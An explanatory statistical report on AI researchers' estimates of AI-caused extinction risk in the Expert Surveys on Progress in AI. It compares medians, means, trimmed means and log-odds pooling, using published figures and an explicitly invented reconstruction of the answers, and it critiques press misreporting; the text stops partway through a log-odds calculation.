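# Mean, median and log-odds summaries of AI researchers' extinction estimates in the 2022 and 2023 Expert Surveys on Progress in AI

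## The surveys, their four risk questions and three ways to summarise the answers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring questionnaire about the future of AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sends it to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most of the questions are about timing, such as when a machine could fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or take over every human occupation. A smaller part covers consequences, and in 2022 and 2023 it included a direct question about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

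Two very different summaries of the answers are in circulation. Depending on the wording of the question, the median answer was 5% or 10% and the mean was between 14% and 21%. Both are calculated correctly from the same answers. A third method, averaging the answers on a log-odds scale, can produce another number.

### Who answered

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the organisers started with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. They left a random half to another research team's survey and wrote to about 4,271 of the rest. Between June and early August, 738 people replied, some only in part, for a response rate of 17%.

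The 2023 round was almost four times as large. This time the organisers kept the whole author list and added four venues: the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) has the arithmetic. The team found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 1,607 turned out to be dead, and offered $50 for taking part. By the close on 24 October 2023, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, or 15% of the working addresses. (Whether those 15% think like the other 85% is a separate problem.)

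Adding venues in 2023 probably did not spoil comparisons with 2022, though it could have if people who publish at AAAI, say, worry more or less than people who publish at NeurIPS. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at one of the two original conferences, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

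### The four questions

Three of the four risk questions are direct, and all three describe the bad outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This report calls that an "extinction-level outcome". The survey's wording is deliberately broader than extinction because the team wanted to include scenarios that amount to the end of humanity even if some people are still alive, as Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

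The three questions differ in the words around that phrase. In the general question, respondents give the probability that "future AI advances" cause an extinction-level outcome. The loss-of-control question narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Neither question has a time limit. The hundred-year question, which the organisers introduced in 2023, is the general question with "within the next 100 years" added at the end.

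The five-outcome question asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity: two good, one neutral, one "on balance bad" and one "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the 2022 questionnaire from AI Impacts, all five boxes start at 0, and the total shown underneath has to reach 100.

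Only the figure in that last box matters here, and it differs slightly from an answer to a direct question. It is conditional on HLMI, whereas an answer to the general question must also account for the respondent's doubts about whether HLMI will ever arrive. It is also vaguer, since extinction is only one example of an outcome the box covers, so a respondent who puts 10% there may have assigned half of it to permanent dictatorship.

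Nobody answered all four questions. In 2023 the survey software gave each respondent one of the three direct questions at random, so that about half got the general question and about a quarter got each of the others. Everyone got the five-outcome question, which came early in the survey and was the only question respondents could not skip. The direct question came near the end. A typical 2023 respondent therefore estimated the probability of something like extinction twice, in two formats.

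This design has caused some confusion about how many people answered. The hundred-year question has only 655 answers in a survey of 2,778 people because most of the others answered a different version. The three versions received 1,321, 661 and 655 answers, for a total of 2,637, or 95% of all respondents. The five-outcome question has 2,704 answers, or 97%. AI Impacts gives the same two percentages in reply to the complaint that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions.

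The complaint is slightly stronger for 2022. Only some respondents received a direct question that year. 149 people answered the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version, together 42% of the 738 respondents, while 559 (76%) answered the five-outcome question. The completion rate was also lower, at 73% compared with 95% in 2023. Question assignment in 2022 was not purely random, because AI Impacts gave people who had taken part in certain earlier surveys the questions they had answered before, to track the same individuals over time.

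Randomly assigning each respondent to one wording makes the effect of the wording easier to detect. Someone who sees two versions side by side will tend to make the answers consistent, which hides that effect. When separate groups see different versions, any difference between their answers comes from the wording or from chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow. The drawback is that answers from different groups may be logically inconsistent, even where any one person's answers should be consistent.

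### The published results

The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact means for the direct questions in both years. The five-outcome rows show only the "extremely bad" category.

| Question | Year | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Loss-of-control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
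| Loss-of-control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Hundred-year | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Five-outcome, worst category | 2022 | 559 | 14% | 5% |
| Five-outcome, worst category | 2023 | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

The peer-reviewed version of the paper came out in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, nearly two years after the preprint, and nothing in it contradicts these figures. The sample sizes are identical in all seven rows. Grace and colleagues again report medians of 5% or 10% for the direct questions, and a fall in the five-outcome mean from 14% to 9%. The journal version shows the means of the direct questions only in a bar chart, so the decimals still come from the preprint and, for 2023, from the AI Impacts results page, which matches the preprint.

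In every row the mean is well above the median, about three times as high for the general question and about twice as high for the loss-of-control question. The gap is too large to be an accident of who happened to get which question. The standard error measures how far the mean of a random sample typically lands from the mean of the whole group, and it equals the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. For the general question in 2023, Grace and colleagues give a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Dividing 23 by the square root of 1,321 gives a standard error of about 0.6 points, while the gap between mean and median is 11 points.

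The 2022 groups were small, so by the same calculation their means have larger standard errors, about 1.8 points for the general question and 2.1 for the loss-of-control question. The shifts from 15.7% to 16.2% and from 20.5% to 19.4% are well within those errors. The direct questions therefore show no detectable change in average opinion between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. On the five-outcome question, the mean fell by 5 points while the median stayed at 5%.

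The organisers lightly edited the answers before averaging them. They removed two answers to the 2023 extinction questions because they were below 0 or above 100. They also converted text to numbers where the meaning seemed plain, so that "10%" became 10 and "<20" became 20. An answer of "<1" would presumably become 1. That makes almost no difference to a mean, but it could matter for a method sensitive to very small numbers.

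### Median, mean and log-odds pool

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, or the point halfway between the two middle answers if the number of answers is even. For the 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023, it is the 661st. The other 1,320 answers affect the median only through their positions in the order, not their sizes.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. When the answers are probabilities from different people, the mean is also called a linear pool. The organisers use one for their forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. They fit a probability curve to each respondent's answers and then average the curves.

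The five-outcome question shows one practical difference between means and medians. Each respondent's five numbers add up to 100%, so the five means do too. On the 2023 results page from AI Impacts, the means are 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%. The medians are 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75%, so they don't form one coherent forecast.

The log-odds pool needs a little more preparation. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

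odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19, and a probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, negative below 50% and positive above 50%. They have no upper or lower limit.

Converting the answers to log-odds changes which ones count as far apart. The gap between 0.1% and 1% is only 0.9 percentage points, while the gap between 1% and 10% is nine. In log-odds, the three answers are about −6.9, −4.6 and −2.2, so the two gaps are almost equal.

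To pool n answers p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, convert each to log-odds, take the ordinary average, and convert the result back into a probability:

L = [ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ)) ] / n

log-odds pool = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

An equivalent method without logarithms is to multiply all n odds together, take the nth root to get their geometric mean, g, and convert g back into a probability, g/(1 + g).

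Suppose three researchers answer the general question with 0.1%, 5% and 50%.

| Answer | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 5% | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is 55.1% divided by three, or 18.4%, and the third researcher's answer contributes 16.7 of those 18.4 points. For the log-odds pool, the last column averages −3.28, which corresponds to odds of 0.0375. Dividing 0.0375 by 1.0375 gives a probability of 3.6%.

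The same three answers give a median of 5%, a mean of 18.4% and a log-odds pool of 3.6%. The mean falls between 5% and 50%, a range in which none of the three researchers answered. The log-odds pool is below the median because the first researcher's answer is further from 5% in log-odds than the third's.

Changing one answer at a time shows what each summary is sensitive to. If the third researcher says 90% instead of 50%, the median stays at 5%, the mean rises from 18.4% to 31.7%, and the log-odds pool doubles from 3.6% to 7.2%. Suppose instead that the third answer stays at 50% and the first drops from 0.1% to 0.001%, or one in a hundred thousand. That is a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point. The median is still 5% and the mean falls only to 18.3%, but the log-odds pool falls from 3.6% to 0.8%.

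If the first researcher writes 0%, the mean is still 18.3% and the median still 5%. But that researcher's odds are now zero, and zero has no logarithm. There is no usable log-odds pool of the three answers until somebody replaces the zero with a small positive number, and the result depends on which number they pick.

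## How the answers are spread between 0% and 100%

In the three-person example, a single answer of 0% left the log-odds pool without a value. Whether this matters for the survey depends on how many respondents wrote 0%, and the gap between the mean and the median depends on how many wrote 50% or 90%. A table of averages doesn't show how many people gave each answer.

AI Impacts has put the full anonymised answers from both the 2022 and 2023 surveys online, so anyone can count them. The published write-ups contain much less. The main text of the 2023 paper charts individual answers for only one of the four risk questions, the five-outcome question, showing a random 800 of them as a row of thin bars. For the three direct questions, Grace and colleagues report a few summary statistics.

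*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, but left out the questions about whether AI's effects will be good or bad. The code is in tadamcz's public repository, *espai*. It can combine forecasts by mean, median or geometric mean of odds, but so far only for the timing questions.

The published statistics on the direct questions constrain the high answers quite tightly but the low ones hardly at all. Counting the answers in the raw file would settle everything marked below as inference.

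### Real counts from the five-outcome question

On the five-outcome question in the 2022 survey, 25% of respondents put exactly 0% on "extremely bad" and 48% put at least 10% there, according to AI Impacts. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports that 9% put it at 50% or higher. From these figures, 27% of respondents gave an answer above zero but below 10%, and 39% gave one from 10% up to just under 50%.

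The 9% of respondents who answered 50% or more in 2022 account for at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in that year's mean. In 2016, only 3% of respondents gave answers that high. The median was 5% in both surveys.

The 2023 figures use different cut-offs. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% to the worst category, 38% gave at least 10%, and 10% gave at least 25%. So 42% of respondents were below 5%, about 20% were from 5% to just under 10%, 28% were from 10% to just under 25%, and 10% were at 25% or above. High estimates look less common than in 2022, when 9% of respondents gave 50% or more. This explains how the mean could fall from 14% to 9% while the median stayed the same.

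The wide spread of answers doesn't come from a split between senior and junior researchers. According to AI Impacts, 59% of people with more than 1,000 citations gave the worst category at least 5%, as did 56.3% of those with more than 10,000. The lowest figure for any group in its table is 48%, for people who had spent 20 years or more in their current field. Even among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48.4% gave the worst category at least 5%.

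### Inferring the quartiles of the direct questions

The most useful statistic that Grace and colleagues report for the direct questions is the interquartile range, which is the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. When the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the lower quartile is the answer a quarter of the way up the list and the upper quartile is the one three quarters of the way up. Grace and colleagues don't report the quartiles themselves.

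For the general question in 2023, the median is 5% and the quartiles are 19 points apart. The lower quartile can't be higher than the median, so it is between 0% and 5%, and the upper quartile is between 19% and 24%. People don't often give estimates like 19%, 21% or 23%. The only pair in which both numbers look like estimates a person would give is 1% and 20%.

The same reasoning works for the other two questions. On the loss-of-control question, the quartiles are 29 points apart and the median is 10%, which suggests quartiles of 1% and 30%. Quartiles of 6% and 35% would also fit, but 6% is an unusual answer. On the hundred-year question, the quartiles are 19.9 points apart, and by far the simplest explanation for the decimal is a lower quartile of 0.1% and an upper quartile of 20%.

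| Question, 2023 | Median | Standard deviation (points) | Interquartile range (points) | Quartiles (inference) | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5% | 23 | 19 | 1% and 20% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control | 10% | 26 | 29 | 1% and 30% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 5% | 22.2 | 19.9 | 0.1% and 20% | 41% |

The shares in the right-hand column come from the journal version of the paper, where Grace and colleagues describe them in two slightly different ways. In the abstract they write of people who gave "at least a 10% chance", but in the results section they write that the same people gave "a greater than 10% chance". Only the first can be correct. The median answer to the loss-of-control question is 10%, so at most half of the answers can be above 10%, but the unrounded share for that question is 51.4%.

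### Heaps at round numbers

The inference about quartiles assumes that people favoured round numbers, and there is good evidence that they did. The interquartile range, for example, was the same in 2022 and 2023 on both questions, at 19 points on the general question and 29 on the loss-of-control question. If the answers were spread smoothly, chance alone would typically shift the upper quartile by a few points in a sample as small as the 149 people who answered the general question in 2022. The two exact matches are much easier to explain if the quartiles fall within large groups of identical answers, because adding or removing some people at either end would then leave the quartiles unchanged.

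The cluster of answers at 5% is the best documented. In the 2023 figures for the five-outcome question, about 20% of respondents, more than 500 people, gave the worst category a probability of at least 5% but less than 10%. Presumably nearly all of them typed 5.

A check that Grace ran for another purpose supports this. She examined how far off the medians could be if the people who dropped out or skipped questions were exactly the least worried ones. In that worst case, the true medians would be at the 47.5th percentile of the answers to one set of questions and the 45th percentile of the answers to the other. AI Impacts reports that the answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

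Heaping keeps the median stable, but makes it jump when it does move. If the general question's median moved from 5%, it would probably go up to 10% or down to 2% or 3%, because hardly anybody gave an answer in between. A difference between a median of 5% and one of 10% may therefore reflect a fairly small shift in the answers. For example, the median is 5% for the general question and 10% for the loss-of-control question, but the shares of people who answered 10% or more are 47% and 51%.

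### The top quarter

Answers to the general question had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points. A symmetrical bell curve with those two values would have about a quarter of its answers below 0%, which is impossible here, so the spread must come from a long tail of high answers.

If the quartiles of 1% and 20% are right, simple arithmetic shows how high the tail must go. The lowest quarter of respondents answered at most 1% each, the next quarter at most 5%, and the third quarter at most 20%. Even if everybody in those three groups gave the maximum, they would contribute only

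(1 + 5 + 20) / 4 = 6.5 points

to the mean. The other 9.7 points have to come from the top quarter. Since a quarter of the people are supplying 9.7 points, their average answer must be at least four times that, or about 39%.

The top quarter's average would be highest if the lower three groups all answered as low as they could (0%, 1% and 5%). Those groups would then contribute 1.5 points to the mean, and the top quarter would average about 59%. So on a question with a median of 5%, the top quarter of respondents gave answers averaging between 39% and 59%.

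Some of those people must have answered above 50%. The standard deviation is 23 points around a mean of 16.2%, and it could not have exceeded about 22 points if everyone had answered 50% or below, even with every respondent at the highest value allowed.

Questions on other topics can produce a tail like this too. Respondents asked for the probability that machines will be able to do every human occupation within 50 years gave a median of 10% and a mean of 24.7%, according to Adamczewski's figures, and 15% of them answered 60% or more. The tail runs downwards for the probability that machines will be able to replace retail salespeople by 2073. The median was 90%, and more than a quarter of respondents answered 100%, while other answers were scattered much lower.

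The tail is on the high side because the median is close to 0%, the bottom of the scale. An answer can be at most 5 percentage points below a median of 5%, but up to 95 points above it. At least when measured in percentage points, an answer can be far from the median only by being higher.

### How many people answered 0%

The bottom of the distribution is much harder to recover, because answers of 0% and 1% have almost the same effect on the mean and the standard deviation. Changing 15 of every 100 answers from 0% to 1% would raise the mean by 0.15 points.

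If the lower quartile on the general question is 1%, as inferred, then fewer than a quarter of the respondents wrote 0%, because otherwise the quartile would also be 0%. The printed statistics are compatible with any share of zeros from none to just under 25%.

Other parts of the survey help narrow this down, though none gives a direct count. In 2022, 25% of respondents gave the worst category 0% on the five-outcome question. But the boxes in that question started at 0, so someone who put 50% on "on balance good" and 50% on "neutral" gave the worst category a zero without typing anything. A zero on a direct question is more likely to be deliberate. For 2023 we know only that at most 36% put 0% on the worst category, because 64% gave non-zero probabilities to both the best and the worst.

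The hundred-year question gives a better clue, because its lower quartile of 0.1% means that about a quarter of those 655 people answered 0.1% or less. There aren't many popular answers between 0% and 0.1%, so zeros probably make up a good part of that quarter. Someone could reasonably answer 0% for the next century and 1% for all time, but the software assigned the questions at random, and it would be strange if zeros were common in one group and almost absent in the other.

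Adamczewski notes that many respondents directly gave probabilities of 0% or 100% on the timing questions. At least 15% answered 0% when asked whether machines would outperform humans at every task within ten years, and at least half did when asked about every occupation. It is much easier to be certain about the next ten years than about a question with no time limit, so these shares can't simply be applied to the general question, but they make it hard to believe that nobody answered 0% to it.

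### A reconstruction of the general question

To show how the three summaries behave on answers with roughly this shape, the table below lists 100 invented answers that closely match the published statistics of the 2023 general question. The second set is a variant with fewer zeros.

| Answer | People, reconstruction | People, variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 4 |
| 1% | 16 | 23 |
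| 2% | 5 | 5 |
| 5% | 15 | 15 |
| 10% | 13 | 13 |
| 20% | 11 | 11 |
| 30% | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 8 | 8 |
| 70% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The reconstruction has a mean of 16.1%, a standard deviation of 23.3 points, a median of 5% and quartiles of 1% and 20%. The median and interquartile range match the published figures exactly, and the mean and standard deviation are within 0.3 points of them. The 25 people with the highest estimates average just under 50%, in the middle of the possible range of 39% to 59%.

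The reconstruction has 45 people at 10% or more, while the published share is 47%. Moving two people from 5% to 10% would correct this and raise the mean to 16.2%, without changing the median or the quartiles. The difference is too small to affect any comparison between the three summaries.

Many other sets of 100 answers would fit the published figures about as well. For example, replacing the two people at 70% and the two at 80% with four at 75% would have almost no effect on any of the summaries. The 15 zeros at the bottom of the table are an equally arbitrary assumption, but changing them would affect the summaries more.

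In the variant, seven of those 15 people answer 1% instead. Its mean is 16.2%, its standard deviation is still 23.3 points, and its median and quartiles are unchanged, so the published statistics give no reason to prefer either version. The evidence from the hundred-year question weakly favours the version with more zeros. The choice between versions makes no practical difference to the mean or median, but the log-odds pool is noticeably higher in the variant because, on the log-odds scale, 1% is far from any number small enough to stand in for zero.

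## What the median and the mean each report

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more and at least half answered 5% or less. People who quote the figure tend to leave out the second part. On the five-outcome question in 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave the worst category at least 5%, and 62% gave it less than 10%.

### The median and the heap at 5%

The median doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are. In the reconstruction of the general question, 15 of the 100 invented people answered 50% or more. If all 15 had answered 10% instead, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would drop from 16.1% to 7.8%.

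The 15 identical answers of 5% make the median even less sensitive, until enough of them change. With all 100 answers in order, these occupy places 41 to 55, and the median lies between places 50 and 51. The median would stay at 5% if four of these answers changed to 10%, or if nine changed to 2%. If six changed to 10%, however, the median would double to 10%, while the mean would rise by only 0.3 percentage points.

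In the 2023 survey, 47% of the 1,321 people who got the general question, or about 620, answered 10% or more. If about 40 more people (3% of the group) had done so, bringing the total to 661, the median would have been 10% instead of the published 5%.

The median of 10% on the loss-of-control question depends on even fewer people. Of the 661 who answered, 340 (51.4%) gave 10% or more, about ten more than half. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%, and if a few more had, it would almost certainly have been 5%, the same as for the other two direct questions.

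A repeat of the survey could well report a much lower median for the loss-of-control question, even if no opinions had changed. Suppose that 51.4% of all the researchers AI Impacts might have reached would answer that question with 10% or more. In a random sample of 661, that share has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so it would fall below half roughly one time in four. The median for the general question is less likely to change by chance. The share answering 10% or more was three points short of half, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so chance would raise the median to 10% a few times in a hundred at most.

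Heaping also makes equal medians weaker evidence that two groups have similar opinions. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Grace uses this to argue that people who are highly concerned about AI risk are not the reason for the 5% headline, which is sound as a claim about the median. But the two groups' opinions could still differ overall, because one group could have three times as many people at 50% or above as the other and still have a median of 5%.

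Small differences between surveys need the same caution. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But Baobao Zhang and colleagues used the same five categories in a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, and Grace and colleagues give its median as 2%. Researchers may really have worried less that year, but because answers heap on round numbers, a slight change in opinion could also have produced the drop.

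### Where the mean gets its percentage points

The mean is easiest to interpret as a share of the respondents' combined probability. If each respondent had 100 points to divide between "AI causes an extinction-level outcome" and "it doesn't", the 1,321 people who answered the general question would have 132,100 points in total and would place about 21,400 of them, or 16.2%, on the outcome. If you picked a respondent at random and adopted their estimate, your overall chance of the outcome would also be 16.2%.

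Grace adds the 2022 means for the two bad categories of the five-outcome question, 17% for "on balance bad" and 14% for "extremely bad". She reads the 31% total as the share of probability that the researchers together put on AI making the world markedly worse.

In the reconstruction, the 15 people who answered 50% or more contribute 9.8 of the mean's 16.1 points. The 30 who answered between 10% and 30% contribute 5.3, and the 55 who answered 5% or less contribute 1.0. The exact split is invented, but the real one can't be very different, since the published statistics imply that the top quarter of respondents contributed at least 9.7 points.

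In the reconstruction, 68 of the 100 people are below the mean, 32 are above it, and nobody is within three points of it, so the mean isn't a typical answer. A sentence like "the average AI researcher thinks there is a 16% chance" may not describe any researcher's view.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace accepts that tiny fractions of a percent might better represent many of the answers of 0% and 1%, but points out that using them would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

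A single extreme answer has little effect on the mean of a large sample. If one person changed their answer from 0% to 100%, the mean of 1,321 answers would rise by 0.08 percentage points. Among the 149 people who answered the general question in 2022, the same change would raise the mean by 0.67 points. The mean is sensitive to the high answers as a group because there are quite a lot of them and they are far from 5%.

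The mean and median can be close even when people disagree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard University, using a question slightly adapted from ESPAI's general question. The audience was not a random sample, but its answers before the event had a median in the 40–60% band and a mean of 50.5%. When the median is near 50%, answers can fall about as far below it as above it, so high and low answers can cancel out in the mean. When the median is 5%, low answers can be at most 5 percentage points below it, so they can't offset many answers far above it.

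### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. To calculate one, you sort the answers, remove the same number from each end, and average the rest. The trimmed means for the reconstruction are as follows.

| Removed at each end | Answers left | Average of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 16.1% |
| 5% | 90 | 13.0% |
| 10% | 80 | 11.0% |
| 25% | 50 | 7.3% |
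| 49% | 2 | 5% |

A 10% trim removes ten people from each end. The ten at the bottom all answered 0%, so they added nothing to the mean, while the ten at the top added 7.3 points. The number of people who answered 0% barely affects the trimmed mean, which is 11.1% in the variant of the reconstruction with eight zeros instead of 15.

Trimming is a good way to limit the effect of mistakes, such as typing 90 instead of 9 or giving the probability that humanity survives instead of the probability that it doesn't. But if the people who answered 80% or 90% meant it, the trimmed mean leaves out the most worried respondents. The result also ranges from 16% to 5% depending on how much is removed, so whoever decides how much to trim has a lot of influence over the answer.

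Grace and colleagues use trimmed means, but not for the risk questions. They ran Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means, to check whether HLMI forecasts had moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and found a statistically significant shift (p = 0.0001). Trimming is easier to justify for dates because a single forecast of the year 10000 can greatly distort an average of years, whereas a probability can't exceed 100%.

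### Sampling error

With the larger sample, the standard error of the general question's mean fell from 1.8 points in 2022 to 0.6 in 2023. The other two direct questions had fewer answers in 2023, and the standard errors of their means were 1.0 points for the loss-of-control question and 0.9 for the hundred-year question.

The range within two standard errors of the sample mean should contain the mean of the wider group about 95% of the time. For the general question, that range was about 12% to 19% in 2022 and 15% to 17.5% in 2023. If AI Impacts had drawn a different random group of authors in 2023, their average answer would probably have been similar.

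A standard error covers only sampling error, and it assumes that the respondents resemble a random sample of the people who could have replied. It doesn't measure whether their estimates are accurate. If every AI researcher in the world had answered, the sampling error would be zero, but the estimates could still be wrong because the researchers shared a mistaken assumption.

A small standard error doesn't mean that respondents agree. Between 2022 and 2023 the standard error for the general question fell by about two thirds because nearly nine times as many people answered it. The standard deviation of their answers barely changed, going from 22.1 to 23 points. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their chart of HLMI forecasts, where the band around the 2023 curve is narrower than the 2022 band. They attribute this to the larger sample, not to convergence between respondents.

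### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of ESPAI in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before, and 2,052 (10%) responded. After removing people they had invited by mistake, the organisers analysed 1,580 responses.

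On the general question, the mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Portfolio also gives figures for the 1,489 pooled answers to the three direct wordings. Their mean was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents answering 10% or more and 26% answering 25% or more. The Czech SMARTmania article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same results in rounded form, a mean of 18% and a median of 10%.

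The median on the general question doubled within about 14 months, while the mean rose by 2.1 points, or about an eighth. A year earlier, on the five-outcome question, the mean had fallen by more than a third while the median did not change.

| Question and period | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome, worst category, 2022 to 2023 | 5%, then 5% | 14%, then 9% | 48%, then 38% |
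| General, 2023 to 2024 | 5%, then 10% | 16.2%, then 18.3% | 47%, then at least 50% (inference) |

The last column helps explain both cases. When most answers in the middle of the range are either 5% or 10%, the median is 5% if fewer than half of respondents answer 10% or more, and 10% otherwise. The median doesn't show how far that share is from half. The share fell by ten points when the median stayed the same, and may have risen by only three or four points when the median doubled. (The bottom row's entry is inferred from the median, since a median of 10% means that at least half of respondents answered 10% or more.)

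#### Why the mean fell and the median didn't

The counts for the two years suggest that high answers became rarer. In 2023, only one person in ten gave the worst category 25% or more. That top tenth can't have averaged more than about 52%, because the people below them who answered at least 5% already contributed 3.8 of the 9 percentage points in the 2023 mean.

The mean falls when fewer people give high answers, but the median doesn't change when somebody goes from 60% to 20%, because both answers are above it. The median would have fallen below 5% only if fewer than half of people had answered at least 5%, and 57.8% still did in 2023. In the reconstruction, if all 15 people at 50% or more answer 20% instead, the mean falls from 16.1% to 9.3% and the median stays at 5%.

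The mean fell by five points, which chance doesn't plausibly explain. The difference between the two years would have a standard error of about one point even if the answers were as widely spread as those to the general question, and they were probably less spread out because their mean was lower.

The means of the five categories must add up to 100%, so a fall in one has to be offset by rises in others. Respondents moved probability out of the worst category and mostly into the milder outcomes. "On balance good" rose from 26% to 29%, "more or less neutral" from 18% to 21%, and "on balance bad" from 17% to 18%, while "extremely good" fell from 24% to 23%. The 2022 figures add up to only 99% because of rounding.

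The median was 5% in both years, but it would have been 10% in 2022 if about a dozen more people had answered 10% or more. The published median would then have halved between 2022 and 2023, and people would probably have described this as a collapse in concern.

#### Why the median doubled and the mean barely moved

The general question's median would have been 10% instead of 5% if another three in every hundred respondents had answered 10% rather than 5%, but that change would have raised the mean by only 0.15 percentage points.

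Most of the 2.1-point rise must therefore have come instead from bigger increases or from more people crossing over. The pooled figures suggest a modest overall shift. With the three direct wordings weighted by their number of answers, the mean rose from 16.6% in the 2023 survey to 18.2% in 2024, and the share of people who answered 10% or above rose from about 47% to 51%. The proportions of people who got each wording may have changed between the rounds, which would slightly affect this comparison.

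Opinion may not have changed even by that much. If the answers were about as spread out as in 2023, and if about half of the 1,489 people were asked the general question, the rise of 2.1 points is roughly two standard errors, which is around the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, and the organisers excluded nearly a quarter of the responses they received in 2024. Either could have changed the mix of respondents.

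None of this amounts to a doubling of concern, although the median did double.

### Press reports of the 5%

AI Impacts' press release gave both numbers, 5% and 16%. Several news sites that covered the 2023 survey reported only the 5%, and some misdescribed it.

IFLScience called it the "mean prediction", twice. None of the four risk questions had a mean below 9%.

BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributed a "5 percent chance" of extinction to over 1,500 researchers, as if they had all given the same answer. The 1,500 figure probably comes from the 57.8% of 2,704 respondents (1,563 people) who gave the worst category at least 5%. About two thirds of those people gave 10% or more. Breezy Scroll made a similar mistake when it wrote that almost 58% of scholars believe there is a 5% risk. Only about 20% of respondents gave an answer from 5% to just under 10%.

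All three mistakes make the researchers look less worried than their answers indicate. Dropping "at least" implies that everyone who answered 20% or 50% answered 5%. Calling the median a mean also hides these higher answers.

After the 2022 survey, Grace warned that "median 5%" could also be misread as meaning that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. If 5% were certain of such an outcome and the rest ruled it out, the mean would be 5% but the median would be 0%. If "expect" means giving a probability of at least 50%, the actual share in 2022 was 9% of respondents.

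Other outlets reported the median correctly. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the organisers framed their questions, but reported that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) kept the "or greater" in both the headline and the text.

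In the abstracts of both versions of their paper, Grace and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the share of respondents who answered 10% or more to the risk questions, instead of a mean or median. That share ranges from 38% to 51% depending on the question. Readers can't mistake it for an average, and it moves only slightly when a few dozen respondents change their answers.

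## The log-odds pool and the answers of exactly 0%

As the three-person example showed, the log-odds pool is very sensitive to differences between very small answers. This is an advantage if the low answers are well founded. If somebody has good evidence that a risk is one in a thousand rather than one in a hundred, that information is important, and taking the mean of their answer and somebody else's 10% loses nearly all of it. But if they typed 0.1% only because it looked suitably small, the pool gives great weight to a distinction they never made. Adamczewski advises using the method only where we can take extreme predictions at face value.

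Nobody seems to have published a log-odds pool of the answers to ESPAI's extinction questions. The calculations below use the reconstruction rather than the real answers, so their results are only illustrative.

### The calculation on 100 answers

It is easiest to start with the 84 people in the reconstruction who answered something other than 0% or 100%.

| Answer | People | Log-odds of one answer | People × log-odds |
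|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | −6.91 | −27.6 |
| 1% | 16 | −4.60 | −73.5 |
| 2% | 5 | −3.89 | −19.5 |
| 5% | 15 | −2.94 | −44.2 |
| 10% | 13 | −2.20 | −28.6 |
| 20% | 11 | −1.39 | −15.2 |
| 30% | 6 | −0.85 | −5.1 |
| 50% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2 | 1.39 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 2 | 2.20 | 4.4 |
| Total | 84 | | −204.8 |

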